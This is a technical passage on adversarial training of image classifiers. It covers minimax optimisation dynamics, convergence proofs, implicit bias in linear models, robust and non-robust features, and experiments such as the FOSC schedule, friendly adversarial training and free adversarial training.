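$$\theta_{t+1}^2 + \delta_{t+1}^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(\theta_t^2 + \delta_t^2)$$

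The point $(\theta, \delta)$ therefore circles the origin and moves a little further out at every step. With $\eta = 0.1$, its distance from the origin grows by about 0.5% per step and doubles in about 140 steps. A smaller step size slows the spiral but doesn't reverse it. Limiting $\delta$ to $[-1, 1]$ stops the outward growth, but $\theta$ then keeps swinging between roughly −1 and 1.

Solving for $\delta$ before each weight update prevents this. The best $\delta$ is 1 when $\theta$ is positive and −1 when it is negative, so the robust loss is $|\theta|$ and each update moves $\theta$ towards zero by $\eta$. From $\theta = 0.25$ with $\eta = 0.1$, the weight goes to 0.15, then alternates between 0.05 and −0.05. It stays within $\eta$ of zero, so a smaller $\eta$ brings it closer.

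PGD training resembles this second procedure, since it freezes the weights and starts a new search for every batch. The search doesn't have to reach the maximum. Suppose $\theta$ is positive and the search takes seven sign steps, each a quarter of the budget. Even from the lowest possible start, $\delta = -1$, it reaches 0.75, which has the correct sign, so the weight update moves in the right direction. In a deep network, a short search isn't guaranteed to end on the correct side.

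Generative adversarial networks can't avoid the problem as easily. They train one network to produce realistic data and another to distinguish it from real data, so the inner problem is to train a whole network. Cevher notes that the approach based on Danskin's theorem doesn't apply here.

The function $|\theta|$ also illustrates a difficulty that remains after the cycling stops. Its slope stays at 1 or −1 however close $\theta$ is to zero, whereas the gradient of a smooth function shrinks near a minimum and the steps shrink with it. Dabouei, Taherkhani and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training*, measured weight gradients on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and found a pattern that would fit kinks like the one at zero. The gradients were larger and varied more between examples in adversarial training than in ordinary training. When the learning rate fell from 0.1 to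 0.01, their size and variance dropped in ordinary training but rose in adversarial training.

This doesn't show that kinks are the cause, since adversarial examples are also harder to fit and so have larger losses. Dabouei and colleagues responded by shrinking any example's weight gradient that exceeded a set length, which improved robust accuracy in their tests. They proved a convergence rate for this method that doesn't depend on the variance of the gradients. But their proof assumes that the average loss is smooth in the weights, and the robust loss may not be smooth where maximisers tie.

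### Convergence in very wide networks

Training can eventually succeed without descent at every step. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) proved a convergence result of this kind for very wide networks in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*. Each weight in these networks stays close to its random starting value during training, so the output remains almost linear in the weights. If the loss is also convex in the output, it is almost convex in the weights for any fixed set of perturbed images.

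The main idea comes from online learning, the study of algorithms that face a new loss function in every round. Let $f_t(\theta)$ be the average loss on the perturbed images that the attack produces in round $t$, and let $\theta^*$ be some fixed set of weights with a low robust loss. Write $g_t$ for the gradient of $f_t$ at the current weights $\theta_t$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the squared distance to $\theta^*$ as follows:

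$$\|\theta_{t+1} - \theta^*\|^2 = \|\theta_t - \theta^*\|^2 - 2\eta\, g_t \cdot (\theta_t - \theta^*) + \eta^2 \|g_t\|^2$$

If $f_t$ is convex, $g_t \cdot (\theta_t - \theta^*)$ is at least $f_t(\theta_t) - f_t(\theta^*)$. So whenever the current weights do clearly worse than $\theta^*$ on the same perturbed images, a small enough step brings them closer to $\theta^*$. They can't keep getting closer forever. If the starting distance is $D$ and no gradient is longer than $G$, adding up $T$ rounds gives

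$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\theta_t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\theta^*) + \frac{D^2}{2\eta T} + \frac{\eta G^2}{2}$$

No attack can raise the loss of $\theta^*$ above its robust loss, so the robust loss can replace the first term on the right. With the best step size, the other two terms add up to $DG/\sqrt{T}$. If $D$ and $G$ are both 1, this is 0.01 after 10,000 rounds. For a wide network, the proof must also bound the small errors from treating the loss as convex.

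This argument still holds when there are ties, because it tracks the distance to good weights and allows the robust loss to rise during training. It also assumes nothing about the quality of the attack, which is a serious weakness because the guarantee covers only the loss on the perturbations the attack found. If the attack returned every image unchanged, the theorem would still hold, but it would describe ordinary training.

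The same guarantee holds in the cycling example. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\delta$ limited to between −1 and 1, the loss $\theta\delta$ averages close to zero over many rounds, as the bound requires. But the robust loss $|\theta|$ averages about two thirds, because $\delta$ lags behind $\theta$. In this theory, a low training loss therefore implies a low robust loss only if the attack comes close to the true maximum.

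Gao and colleagues also proved that weights with a robust loss near zero exist close to the random start. This proof requires an unusual activation function and a width that grows exponentially with the input dimension. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and even $2^{784}$ has 237 digits. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) reduced the requirement to a polynomial width and used ordinary ReLUs, but its guarantee still covers only the loss under the attack used in training.

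Lazy training may also be a poor model of the networks that adversarial training makes robust in practice, because Wang, Mianjy and colleagues proved that lazily trained networks stay vulnerable.

Other theories assume an easier inner problem. *Optimal Deterministic First-Order Oracle Complexity for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2026) studies how many gradient computations an algorithm needs when the inner problem is concave but the outer problem isn't convex. One of its proofs uses strong concavity, where the function curves downward by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The maximiser is then unique, so the maximum is differentiable by Danskin's theorem. The steep distance penalty that Sinha and colleagues used makes the inner problem strongly concave, but the inner problem in ordinary PGD training isn't.

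## How the inner maximisation shapes the learned model

Many sets of weights can have a low robust loss, and proofs that training lowers this loss do not show which set training reaches. For linear models, the inner maximum has an exact formula, and theorists have used it to work out which weights adversarial training reaches.

### A weight penalty inside the loss

For a linear classifier under a maximum-norm attack, let $m = y(w \cdot x) - \epsilon\|w\|_1$ be the margin left after the attack. The gradient of the adversarial logistic loss with respect to the weights is

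$$p\,\left(\epsilon\,\text{sign}(w) - y x\right), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong label on the attacked input. The first term pulls every weight towards zero with strength $\epsilon p$, so the pull fades as the classifier becomes confident in the correct label. An ordinary penalty adds $\lambda\|w\|_1$ to the clean loss and pulls with strength $\lambda$ however large the margins are.

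With a budget of 0.2, the classifier $w = (2, -1)$ from the first section has an adversarial loss of 0.51 at $x = (1, 1)$, $y = +1$. Multiplying the weights by ten lowers that loss to 0.02. If there is no attack and the loss instead includes an ordinary $\ell_1$ penalty of strength 0.2, the same change raises the total from 0.91 to 6.00.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) showed in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that the two kinds of penalty can still lead to the same classifier. They studied linear classifiers with the exponential loss, $e^{-\text{margin}}$, on training data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. Such data have a critical budget, up to which some linear classifier can still get every attacked training example right.

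Below the critical budget, the robust loss has no minimum and approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. Above it, every classifier gets at least one attacked example wrong, and larger weights increase the loss on that example. The robust loss then has a single minimum, and the weights at that minimum also minimise the clean loss plus an ordinary norm penalty of some strength.

*Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* notes that adversarial training of a linear model is a convex problem. Above the critical budget, any method that finds the minimum therefore returns the same classifier. Below it, many boundaries let the robust loss approach zero, and the training algorithm determines which one the model learns. Theorists call an algorithm's tendency to reach a particular boundary its implicit bias.

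### Which boundary gradient descent finds

Li and colleagues proved that, for a Euclidean budget below the critical one, adversarial training by gradient descent converges to the boundary farthest from its nearest training example. Ordinary training converges to the same boundary. The attack lowers each margin by $\epsilon\|w\|_2$, which is the same for all weight vectors of a given length, so it can't change which of them has the largest worst-case margin.

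Adversarial training can get there much faster, however. If the budget is chosen to suit the number of steps $T$, the error in the boundary's direction after $T$ steps is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, compared with $1/\log T$ for ordinary training. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes about 10,000 steps with adversarial training and $e^{100}$ with ordinary training. But the bound on the robust loss gets worse near the critical budget, and at 90% of that budget it is 100 times as large as for a budget near zero.

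A maximum-norm budget does change the boundary. Gradient descent then converges to the weight vector of Euclidean length 1 that maximises the smallest margin under attack. The attack lowers each margin by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, while gradient descent imposes the restriction on Euclidean length.

As a small example, let the training set be (2, 1) with label +1 and (−2, −1) with label −1, so that both examples always have the same margin. For positive weights, the attacked margin is $(2-\epsilon)w_1 + (1-\epsilon)w_2$, and the best weight direction is $(2-\epsilon,\, 1-\epsilon)$. The last column gives the maximum-norm size of the perturbation needed to reach the resulting boundary.

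| Training budget | Direction of the weights | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | (3, 1) | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | (11, 1) | 1.92 |
| From 1 to just below 2 | (1, 0) | 2.00 |

At a budget of 1, the attacker can cancel the second coordinate completely, and the model's weight on that coordinate falls to zero. The most robust boundary uses the first coordinate alone, but gradient descent finds it only if the training budget is at least 1.

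### Matching the optimiser to the budget

A different optimiser can find the most robust boundary at any budget. In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) studied steepest descent, a family of methods that take the best small step as measured in a chosen norm. Gradient descent is the Euclidean version. The version for $\|w\|_1$ is coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient entry.

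Tsilivis and colleagues proved that, with the exponential loss and infinitesimally small steps, training converges to the classifier that minimises the chosen norm among those that classify every attacked training example correctly by a fixed margin. In the example above, coordinate descent changes only the first weight, so it ends at (1, 0) even with a budget of zero.

*The best algorithm for adversarial training* therefore recommends training linear models by steepest descent in the dual of the budget's norm, which is $\|w\|_1$ for a maximum-norm budget. Tsilivis and colleagues found that the best choice also depends on the data. They compared upper bounds on the robust test error of classifiers with a small $\|w\|_1$ and classifiers with a small Euclidean norm.

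Suppose the true weights and the inputs each have only $k$ nonzero entries out of $d$. A maximum-norm attack then adds a term proportional to $\epsilon k$ to the first bound and one proportional to $\epsilon\sqrt{kd}$ to the second. For $k = 10$ and $d = 3{,}072$, these are about $10\epsilon$ and $175\epsilon$. But if all the true weights matter and only the inputs are sparse, the attack adds terms of the same order to both bounds, and the other terms favour the Euclidean norm.

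A larger upper bound doesn't prove a larger error, but simulations on Gaussian data agreed with the bounds. Gradient descent and coordinate descent had similar gaps between training and test accuracy without an attack, but gradient descent had the larger gap under a maximum-norm attack. Gradient descent did better when Tsilivis and colleagues wrote each weight as the difference of two squares, which changes the path of training but not the set of classifiers the model can represent. In deep networks, they found evidence that the choice of algorithm affects robustness more as the allowed perturbation grows.

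### The exact path of training

In *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, Sabelli (2026) calculated the whole path of training for single-index models, whose output depends on the input only through one weighted sum $w \cdot x$. The inputs come from one or two Gaussian clusters, and each training step uses a new example. The budget is Euclidean, and Sabelli solves the inner maximisation exactly instead of running PGD.

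The results are easiest to read for least-squares regression with a single cluster centred at zero. Let the correct output be $w^* \cdot x$, without noise, so the error is $r = w \cdot x - w^* \cdot x$. The attacker can change $w \cdot x$ by up to $\epsilon\|w\|$ in either direction and will choose the direction that enlarges the error, so the loss becomes $\frac{1}{2}(|r| + \epsilon\|w\|)^2$. Averaging over the inputs gives the robust risk

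$$R_{\text{adv}}(w) = R(w) + \epsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\|w\|\sqrt{2R(w)} + \tfrac{\epsilon^2}{2}\|w\|^2$$

Here $R(w)$ is the clean risk, the average of $r^2/2$. The factor $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 0.80, is the average size of a standard normal number.

Sabelli showed that in high dimensions training behaves like the solution of a stochastic differential equation:

$$dw = -\eta_{\text{eff}}\left(\nabla R(w) + \lambda_{\text{eff}}\,w\right)dt + \eta\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{d}\,R_{\text{adv}}(w)\,K}\;dB$$

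One unit of time $t$ is $d$ training steps, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $K$ is the covariance of the inputs. The term with $dB$ is random noise, which arises because each step uses a single example. The first term is a step of ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared length of the weights. Its learning rate and penalty depend on the ratio $q = \|w\|/\sqrt{2R(w)}$, which compares the size of the weights with the size of the errors:

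$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \eta\left(1 + \epsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,q\right), \qquad \lambda_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\epsilon^2 + \epsilon\sqrt{2/\pi}\,/\,q}{1 + \epsilon\sqrt{2/\pi}\;q}$$

With a budget of 1, raising $q$ from 0.1 to 10 increases the effective learning rate from $1.08\eta$ to $8.98\eta$ and cuts the effective penalty from 8.3 to 0.12. So the penalty weakens relative to the data term as the errors shrink, much as it does in classification. But the direct pull on the weights, $\eta_{\text{eff}}\lambda_{\text{eff}}$, never drops below $\eta\epsilon^2$.

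As $d$ grows, the randomness in overall quantities such as the robust risk becomes negligible, and they follow a system of ordinary differential equations. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance $k_j$, the weight follows

$$\frac{dw_j}{dt} = -\eta_{\text{eff}}\left((k_j + \lambda_{\text{eff}})\,w_j - k_j w_j^*\right)$$

If $q$ converges, the weight ends at $k_j/(k_j + \lambda_{\text{eff}})$ times its true value. With an effective penalty of 1, a direction with variance 9 keeps 90% of its true weight and one with variance 1/9 keeps 10%. Sabelli uses simulations to support the assumption that $q$ converges, but doesn't prove it.

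The equations also predict two thresholds for the budget when the learning rate is very small. If the inputs have variance 1 in every direction, adversarial training recovers the true weights at budgets up to 0.80. Between 0.80 and 1.25 it shrinks them, to half their true size at a budget of 1, and from 1.25 onwards it reduces them to zero.

Another prediction is that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the weights with the lowest robust risk. Without an attack, some constant rates do, because every example's gradient is zero at $w^*$. Under attack, an example with zero error still has a loss of $\frac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\|w^*\|^2$, whether the attack pushes the output up or down. The weight gradient is generally not zero in either case, so individual updates don't shrink to zero as the weights approach $w^*$. A constant rate therefore leaves the clean risk above zero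 even when the budget is small enough for $w^*$ to minimise the robust risk.

Sabelli compared two ideal schedules, one that reduces the distance to the best weights as fast as possible and one that reduces the robust risk as fast as possible. They perform similarly if the inputs vary about equally in all directions. Otherwise, the second schedule can take much smaller steps, although a large budget narrows the difference. Neither can be used in practice, because both require knowing the true weights.

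### Robust and non-robust features

All these effects in linear models follow from an exact solution of the inner problem. Deep networks have no such solution, so researchers mostly train them and then examine what they have learned.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of $y f(x)$ is positive. A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive under the worst allowed perturbation of each input, and non-robust if such perturbations can make it negative.

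Both coordinates in the example above are useful. With a budget of 1.2, the attacker can only reduce the first from 2 to 0.8 but can flip the sign of the second, from 1 to −0.2, so the second is non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues argue that image data contain many non-robust features and that ordinary training uses them because they help predict the label.

Their key experiment tested whether such features are enough to classify ordinary images. They took each training image, chose a target class, and perturbed the image slightly until a normally trained network predicted that class. They then relabelled the image with the target class, so an image that a person still sees as a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network normally on these images and tested it on the original test images with their correct labels.

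| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the stricter test because, if every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that relied on the visible dog would also classify the test dogs as cats. The new networks must therefore have learned something useful from the perturbations.

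Ilyas and colleagues discuss two qualifications. Gabriel Goh found that robust features can account for a small part of the accuracy when the targets are random. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a network could not learn a good classifier, so non-robust features aren't the only possible cause of adversarial examples.

A second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues bears more directly on adversarial training. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activations as the training image in the next-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network. A network trained normally on these altered images had good accuracy on both clean and attacked test images. When they used a normally trained network to make the images, the network trained on them had almost no robustness. This suggests that adversarial training changes which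 features a network uses, and that a network trained on the altered images learns to use the same features.

Ilyas and colleagues also derived this selection for a simple case, two Gaussian clusters with opposite means and the same covariance $\Sigma$. They fitted the means and the covariance by maximum likelihood while an attacker perturbed the inputs within a small Euclidean budget. The fitted means stay correct, but the fitted covariance becomes

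$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + cI + \sqrt{c\,\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $c$ tends to grow with the budget. If $c$ is 0.1, a variance of 1 becomes 1.19, while a variance of 0.01 becomes 0.137. The classifier divides the difference between the means by the variance, so its weight in the low-variance direction falls by a factor of almost 14. Sabelli's regression weights shrink most in low-variance directions too.

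If different networks learn similar non-robust features, perturbations computed on one should fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images with fixed targets. Designs that learned more from these images were easier to fool with perturbations computed on the original network.

Mądry and colleagues had measured such transfers on CIFAR-10. PGD perturbations computed on one normally trained network reduced an independently trained copy's accuracy to 0.0%, but lowered a PGD-trained network's accuracy only from 87.3% to 86.0%. This is consistent with the PGD-trained network ignoring many of the features that the normally trained networks share, but it doesn't show which features those are.

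### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) proposed a more detailed mechanism in *Feature Purification*. They assume that each input combines a few patterns from a long list, plus noise. In ordinary training, a hidden unit learns mainly one pattern but also picks up tiny amounts of many others, which they call a dense mixture. Few patterns appear in any one input, so the mixture hardly affects clean accuracy, but an attacker can add a little of every pattern at once.

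Suppose a unit has weight 1 on its own pattern and 0.02 on each of 10,000 others, where all the patterns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. When ten of the other patterns are present with random signs, they typically shift the unit's input by about 0.06. An attacker with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 can shift it by 1.12, which is enough to cancel the unit's own pattern. Without the small weights on the other patterns, the attacker could shift it by only 0.5.

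According to Allen-Zhu and Li, adversarial training removes these mixtures and leaves the main patterns in place. They proved this for a two-layer ReLU network on data of this kind, where training against a simple gradient attack makes the network robust to every perturbation of the same size. They also proved that no linear classifier can be this robust on the same task. On CIFAR-10 they could only illustrate the effect experimentally, because there is no known list of the patterns in real images.

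### Network capacity and learned filters

Fitting whole boxes around the training images can require a more complicated boundary than fitting the images alone. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by repeatedly doubling the size of a small MNIST network, which began with two filters in its first layer. The smallest networks learned to classify digits in ordinary training, but after PGD training they predicted the same class for every image. As the networks grew, the loss on the adversarial examples fell.

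The inner maximisation may explain why a small network collapses in this way. A network that ignores its input and gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% has a loss of ln 10, about 2.30, which no perturbation can raise. If a small network's robust loss would otherwise exceed 2.30, ignoring the input lowers it. Sabelli's regression weights fall to zero at large budgets for a similar reason. But Mądry and colleagues only observed the collapse, and training may have missed a better solution.

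"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" compared a standard network on CIFAR-10 with one whose layers were ten times wider. PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 points in the standard network, from 92.7% to 79.4%, and by 7.9 points in the wide one. Against a 20-step PGD attack, the PGD-trained wide network was 2.1 points more accurate than the PGD-trained standard network. The extra width therefore improved clean accuracy more than robustness.

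Mądry and colleagues also inspected the weights of two PGD-trained MNIST networks. Only three of the 32 filters in the first layer were active, and each had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes $\text{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta)$ for each pixel value $x$, so it outputs zero for dark pixels and a positive number for bright ones. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, an attack with a budget of 0.3 can raise a pixel value from 0.1 to 0.4 without changing the filter's output.

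These thresholds can also leave an attacker without a useful gradient. At a pixel value of 0.4, the same filter has zero gradient, although raising the value to 0.7 would switch the filter on. This might partly explain why extra random starts found so many more adversarial examples on the MNIST network.

The later layers had changed too. The second layer had few large weights, and the output layers of both networks favoured some classes over others in much the same way. Mądry and colleagues suggest that training made the networks less likely to predict classes that are easy to attack. They then tried to build these properties into networks by hand, without adversarial training, but a simple PGD attack fooled those networks on every test image.

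## Experiments that vary the adversary during training

Researchers can test how much the inner maximisation matters for a deep network by changing only the adversary during training and comparing the resulting networks. They have changed how long the adversary's search runs, how often it restarts and what it maximises.

### A measure of how far the search has got

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed the first-order stationary condition (FOSC) to measure how well a search had solved the inner problem for each image. The loss is a poor measure of this because its maximum is much higher for some images than for others. FOSC adapts the Frank-Wolfe gap, a standard measure for constrained problems.

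Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at the perturbed image $x + \delta$. The tangent there predicts that moving to another perturbation $\delta'$ raises the loss by $(\delta' - \delta) \cdot g$. FOSC is the largest such rise anywhere in the box:

$$c(\delta) = \max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty \le \epsilon} (\delta' - \delta) \cdot g = \epsilon \|g\|_1 - \delta \cdot g$$

The second form follows because the best $\delta'$ sets each entry to $\epsilon$ times the sign of the corresponding gradient entry, as FGSM does. The product $\delta' \cdot g$ is then $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries.

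If the gradient is (3, −1) and the budget is 0.1, the first term is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. For the perturbation (0.1, 0.05), the inner product is 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25, so FOSC is 0.15. The second coordinate has the wrong sign, and moving it from 0.05 to −0.1 at a slope of 1 would gain that 0.15. For (0.1, −0.1), the inner product is 0.4 and FOSC is zero.

FOSC is zero whenever each coordinate either has no slope or already sits at the edge its slope points toward. A point with zero FOSC may not be a global maximum. The made-up loss from the first section, $1 - \delta + \max(0, 4\delta - 1)$, has a FOSC of zero at $\delta = -1$, where the loss is 2 and the true maximum is 3. Gradient masking also produces a FOSC of zero when the computer rounds a gradient to zero, even at the clean image, before the search has moved.

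FOSC also scales with the gradient. If the gradient above shrinks to (0.3, −0.1), the perturbation (0.1, 0.05) has a FOSC of 0.015, although it is just as far from the best corner.

### FOSC and robustness

Wang and colleagues first checked FOSC on an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network trained against PGD-10. They attacked the test images and sorted the results into 20 groups by FOSC. Across the groups, accuracy fell and loss rose roughly linearly as FOSC decreased. During individual PGD runs, FOSC fell steadily towards zero, while the losses levelled off at very different values.

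They then trained networks with 20 PGD steps and step sizes from an eighth of the budget to the whole budget. Steps of a half or a quarter of the budget gave the most robust networks, and with these steps the FOSC values of the adversarial examples from the end of training were clustered most tightly around zero. The loss distribution of these examples was almost the same for every step size, so the difference would not have been visible from the loss alone.

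The number of steps mattered much less. When each step was a sixth of the budget, going from 10 steps to 40 barely changed robustness or FOSC. Twelve steps of that size are enough to cross the whole box.

Low FOSC may be a result of robustness as well as a cause. A smooth loss surface would be easier to search and might also make the network more robust. Comparing networks after training can't separate the two explanations.

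### A weaker adversary early in training

Wang and colleagues also measured FOSC at epochs 10, 60 and 100 of a 120-epoch run. FOSC was much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100, where the distributions were nearly identical. They concluded that the search easily finds strong adversarial examples early in training, and suspected that the network overfits to them.

Deng and colleagues also found that the search gets harder during training, which supports the first conclusion. But the drift in FOSC is weaker evidence than it seems, because a network that has learned little may have small input gradients, which lower FOSC however good the search is.

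A direct test of the suspicion was to weaken the early adversary. Wang and colleagues replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs and left the remaining epochs unchanged. The final network was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout, and PGD reached lower FOSC values late in training. Since only the early adversary differed, this is good evidence that solving the inner problem well at the start isn't necessary and can do harm. (Using FGSM for the whole of training can lead to a sudden collapse.)

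They suggested that very hard examples might prevent the network from learning useful features early on, or lead it to learn needlessly complex ones. Their experiments don't test either mechanism.

### The FOSC schedule

Wang and colleagues turned this result into a schedule that makes the adversary gradually stronger. At epoch $t$, the search on each image stops as soon as its FOSC reaches a threshold

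$$c_t = \max\left(c_{\max} - \frac{t}{T'}\, c_{\max},\; 0\right)$$

or after ten PGD steps. For CIFAR-10 they set $c_{\max}$ to 0.5 and $T'$ to 100, out of 120 epochs. The threshold is therefore 0.25 at epoch 50 and 0.1 at epoch 80. A perturbation with a FOSC of 0.15 would be good enough at epoch 50, but at epoch 80 the search would continue. From epoch 100 the threshold is zero, which generally means the full ten steps. (The printed algorithm has the comparison the wrong way round and would continue only on images that have already met the threshold.)

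They compared the schedule with ordinary PGD training and with curriculum adversarial training, a 2018 method by Cai and colleagues that raises the number of PGD steps over time. A fixed number of steps can leave some images with weak perturbations and others with strong ones, while the FOSC threshold adjusts to each image. The last column below shows accuracy under 30 steps of PGD on the gap between class scores instead of cross-entropy.

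| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | PGD | 66.3% | 48.7% | 40.0% | 36.3% |
| 8 layers | Curriculum | 72.4% | 50.5% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
| 8 layers | FOSC schedule | 72.2% | 52.8% | 42.4% | 37.3% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Wide | Curriculum | 77.4% | 57.2% | 46.1% | 42.3% |
| Wide | FOSC schedule | 85.0% | 63.5% | 48.7% | 47.3% |

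The schedule gained 2.4 points under PGD-20 on the small network and 2.9 on the wide one. The gains fall to 0.9 and 1.5 points if we take the lower of the last two columns for each network, which is the better estimate of robustness.

On the small network, the schedule mostly improved accuracy in general. Clean accuracy rose by almost six points, while the share of correctly classified images that remained so under PGD-20 fell slightly, from about 60% to 59%. On the wide network, clean accuracy fell but that share rose from about 52% to 57%, so the network became more resistant to the attack.

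The benefit shrank when Wang and colleagues reduced the budget for training and testing to 2/255, where the inner problem is easier. On MNIST, accuracy under PGD-20 rose only from 90.6% to 91.3%.

### The convergence theorem

Wang and colleagues proved that training converges if FOSC stays low. Let $\Phi$ be the robust loss averaged over the training set, and suppose every perturbation used in training has a FOSC of at most $c$. With a suitable learning rate, after $T$ weight updates,

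$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla \Phi(\theta_t)\|^2 \;\le\; 4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\beta\Delta}{T}} + \frac{2\kappa^2 c}{\mu}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance from using random batches, $\Delta$ is how far the robust loss starts above its minimum, and $\beta$ limits how fast its gradient changes with the weights. The constant $\kappa$ limits how fast the weight gradient changes with the perturbation. The theorem assumes the loss is strongly concave in the box, with downward curvature of at least $\mu$ in every direction.

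The proof first shows that the perturbation is within $\sqrt{c/\mu}$ of the true maximiser. This follows from strong concavity and FOSC, which ensures that the tangent at the perturbation rises by at most $c$ between the two points. The weight gradient is then wrong by at most $\kappa\sqrt{c/\mu}$. If all the other constants are 1 and $c$ is 0.01, the first term of the bound is 0.04 after 10,000 updates and keeps shrinking, while the second stays at 0.02.

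This addresses the worry from the section on weight updates that a perturbation with nearly the highest loss might have a misleading weight gradient. But it assumes strong concavity, which rules out separate maxima, and Mądry and colleagues measured dips between maxima on real networks. The theorem also can't explain why the schedule helps, because a smaller $c$ always improves the bound, which is a reason to use a strong adversary from the first epoch.

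### Stopping soon after a mistake

In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) propose friendly adversarial training, which runs PGD until the network misclassifies the image and then takes $\tau$ more steps. If $\tau$ is 1 and the prediction changes at the third step, the search ends after the fourth. An image that stays correctly classified gets the maximum number of steps. When $\tau = 0$, an image that the network already misclassifies isn't perturbed.

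The reason for stopping the search early is that a full search can push an image deep into another class's region. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on two CIFAR-10 classes and plotted the outputs of a later layer. Under PGD-20, the outputs for the two classes were badly mixed, which makes the classes hard to separate. The outputs stayed mostly apart when the search stopped as soon as the network misclassified the image.

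Stopping early still gives a valid bound on the robust error, because an image counts as one error once a perturbation causes a misclassification, regardless of how high the loss is.

The adversary also gets stronger without a schedule. The search needs more steps to cause a mistake as the network improves, and Zhang and colleagues saw the average number of steps rise throughout training. Raising $\tau$ steadily lowered clean accuracy, but robust accuracy stopped improving at a $\tau$ of about 2.

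Friendly training with a budget of 8/255 reached 89.3% clean accuracy and 46.1% accuracy under PGD-20 on the same wide network design that Mądry and colleagues used. Compared with ordinary PGD training, deliberately solving the inner maximisation less well improved clean accuracy by two percentage points without reducing measured robustness.

Friendly training also tolerates larger budgets. With ordinary PGD training, the robust accuracy of an 18-layer network dropped sharply once the training budget exceeded about 0.06 (15/255). The wide network, given friendly training with a budget of 16/255 and tested at 8/255, reached 87.0% clean accuracy, 49.9% under PGD-20 and 48.7% under the score-gap attack. This gain comes from changing both the budget and the stopping rule, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the search.

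The results were closer for TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that also trains on the clean images. With its usual robust setting, TRADES reached 84.9% accuracy on clean images and 56.6% under PGD-20. Early stopping raised clean accuracy to 86.6% and lowered accuracy under PGD-20 to 56.0%.

### Reusing gradients

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, weakened the search to save time. Ordinary PGD training spends most of its computation on gradients with respect to the input and then discards them. But the backward pass that computes the weight gradient can also produce the input gradient at almost no extra cost. Their free adversarial training uses each backward pass for both updates:

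1. Add the current perturbation to the batch and compute both gradients.
2. Update the weights.
3. Move the perturbation by a full step of size $\epsilon$ along the sign of the input gradient, and clip it to the box.
4. Repeat on the same batch, $m$ times in all.
5. Carry the last perturbation over to the next batch as its starting point.

They also divide the number of epochs by $m$, so the total number of weight updates stays the same.

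The input gradient in the third step comes from the weights before their update, so the perturbation always lags behind the network. The same simultaneous updating led to cycling for the loss $\theta\delta$, but full-size steps limit the cycling. Starting from $\theta = 0.25$ and $\delta = 0$, with a learning rate of 0.1 and $\delta$ between −1 and 1, $\theta$ ends up swinging between −0.15 and 0.15. This is wider than with an exact search, but much narrower than when $\delta$ takes small steps.

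Shafahi and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with the wide network and a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| Free, $m = 2$ | 91.5% | 33.9% | 816 |
| Free, $m = 4$ | 87.8% | 41.2% | 800 |
| Free, $m = 8$ | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 |
| Free, $m = 10$ | 83.9% | 46.3% | 785 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 |

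With $m = 8$, free training took about a seventh as long as PGD training and produced a slightly more robust model. It was still ahead when the attack used ten random restarts, with 46.3% accuracy compared with 45.5% for PGD training. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD-20 was 25.9% for free training with $m = 8$ and 22.8% for seven-step PGD training. Plots of the loss around a few images showed no sign of gradient masking.

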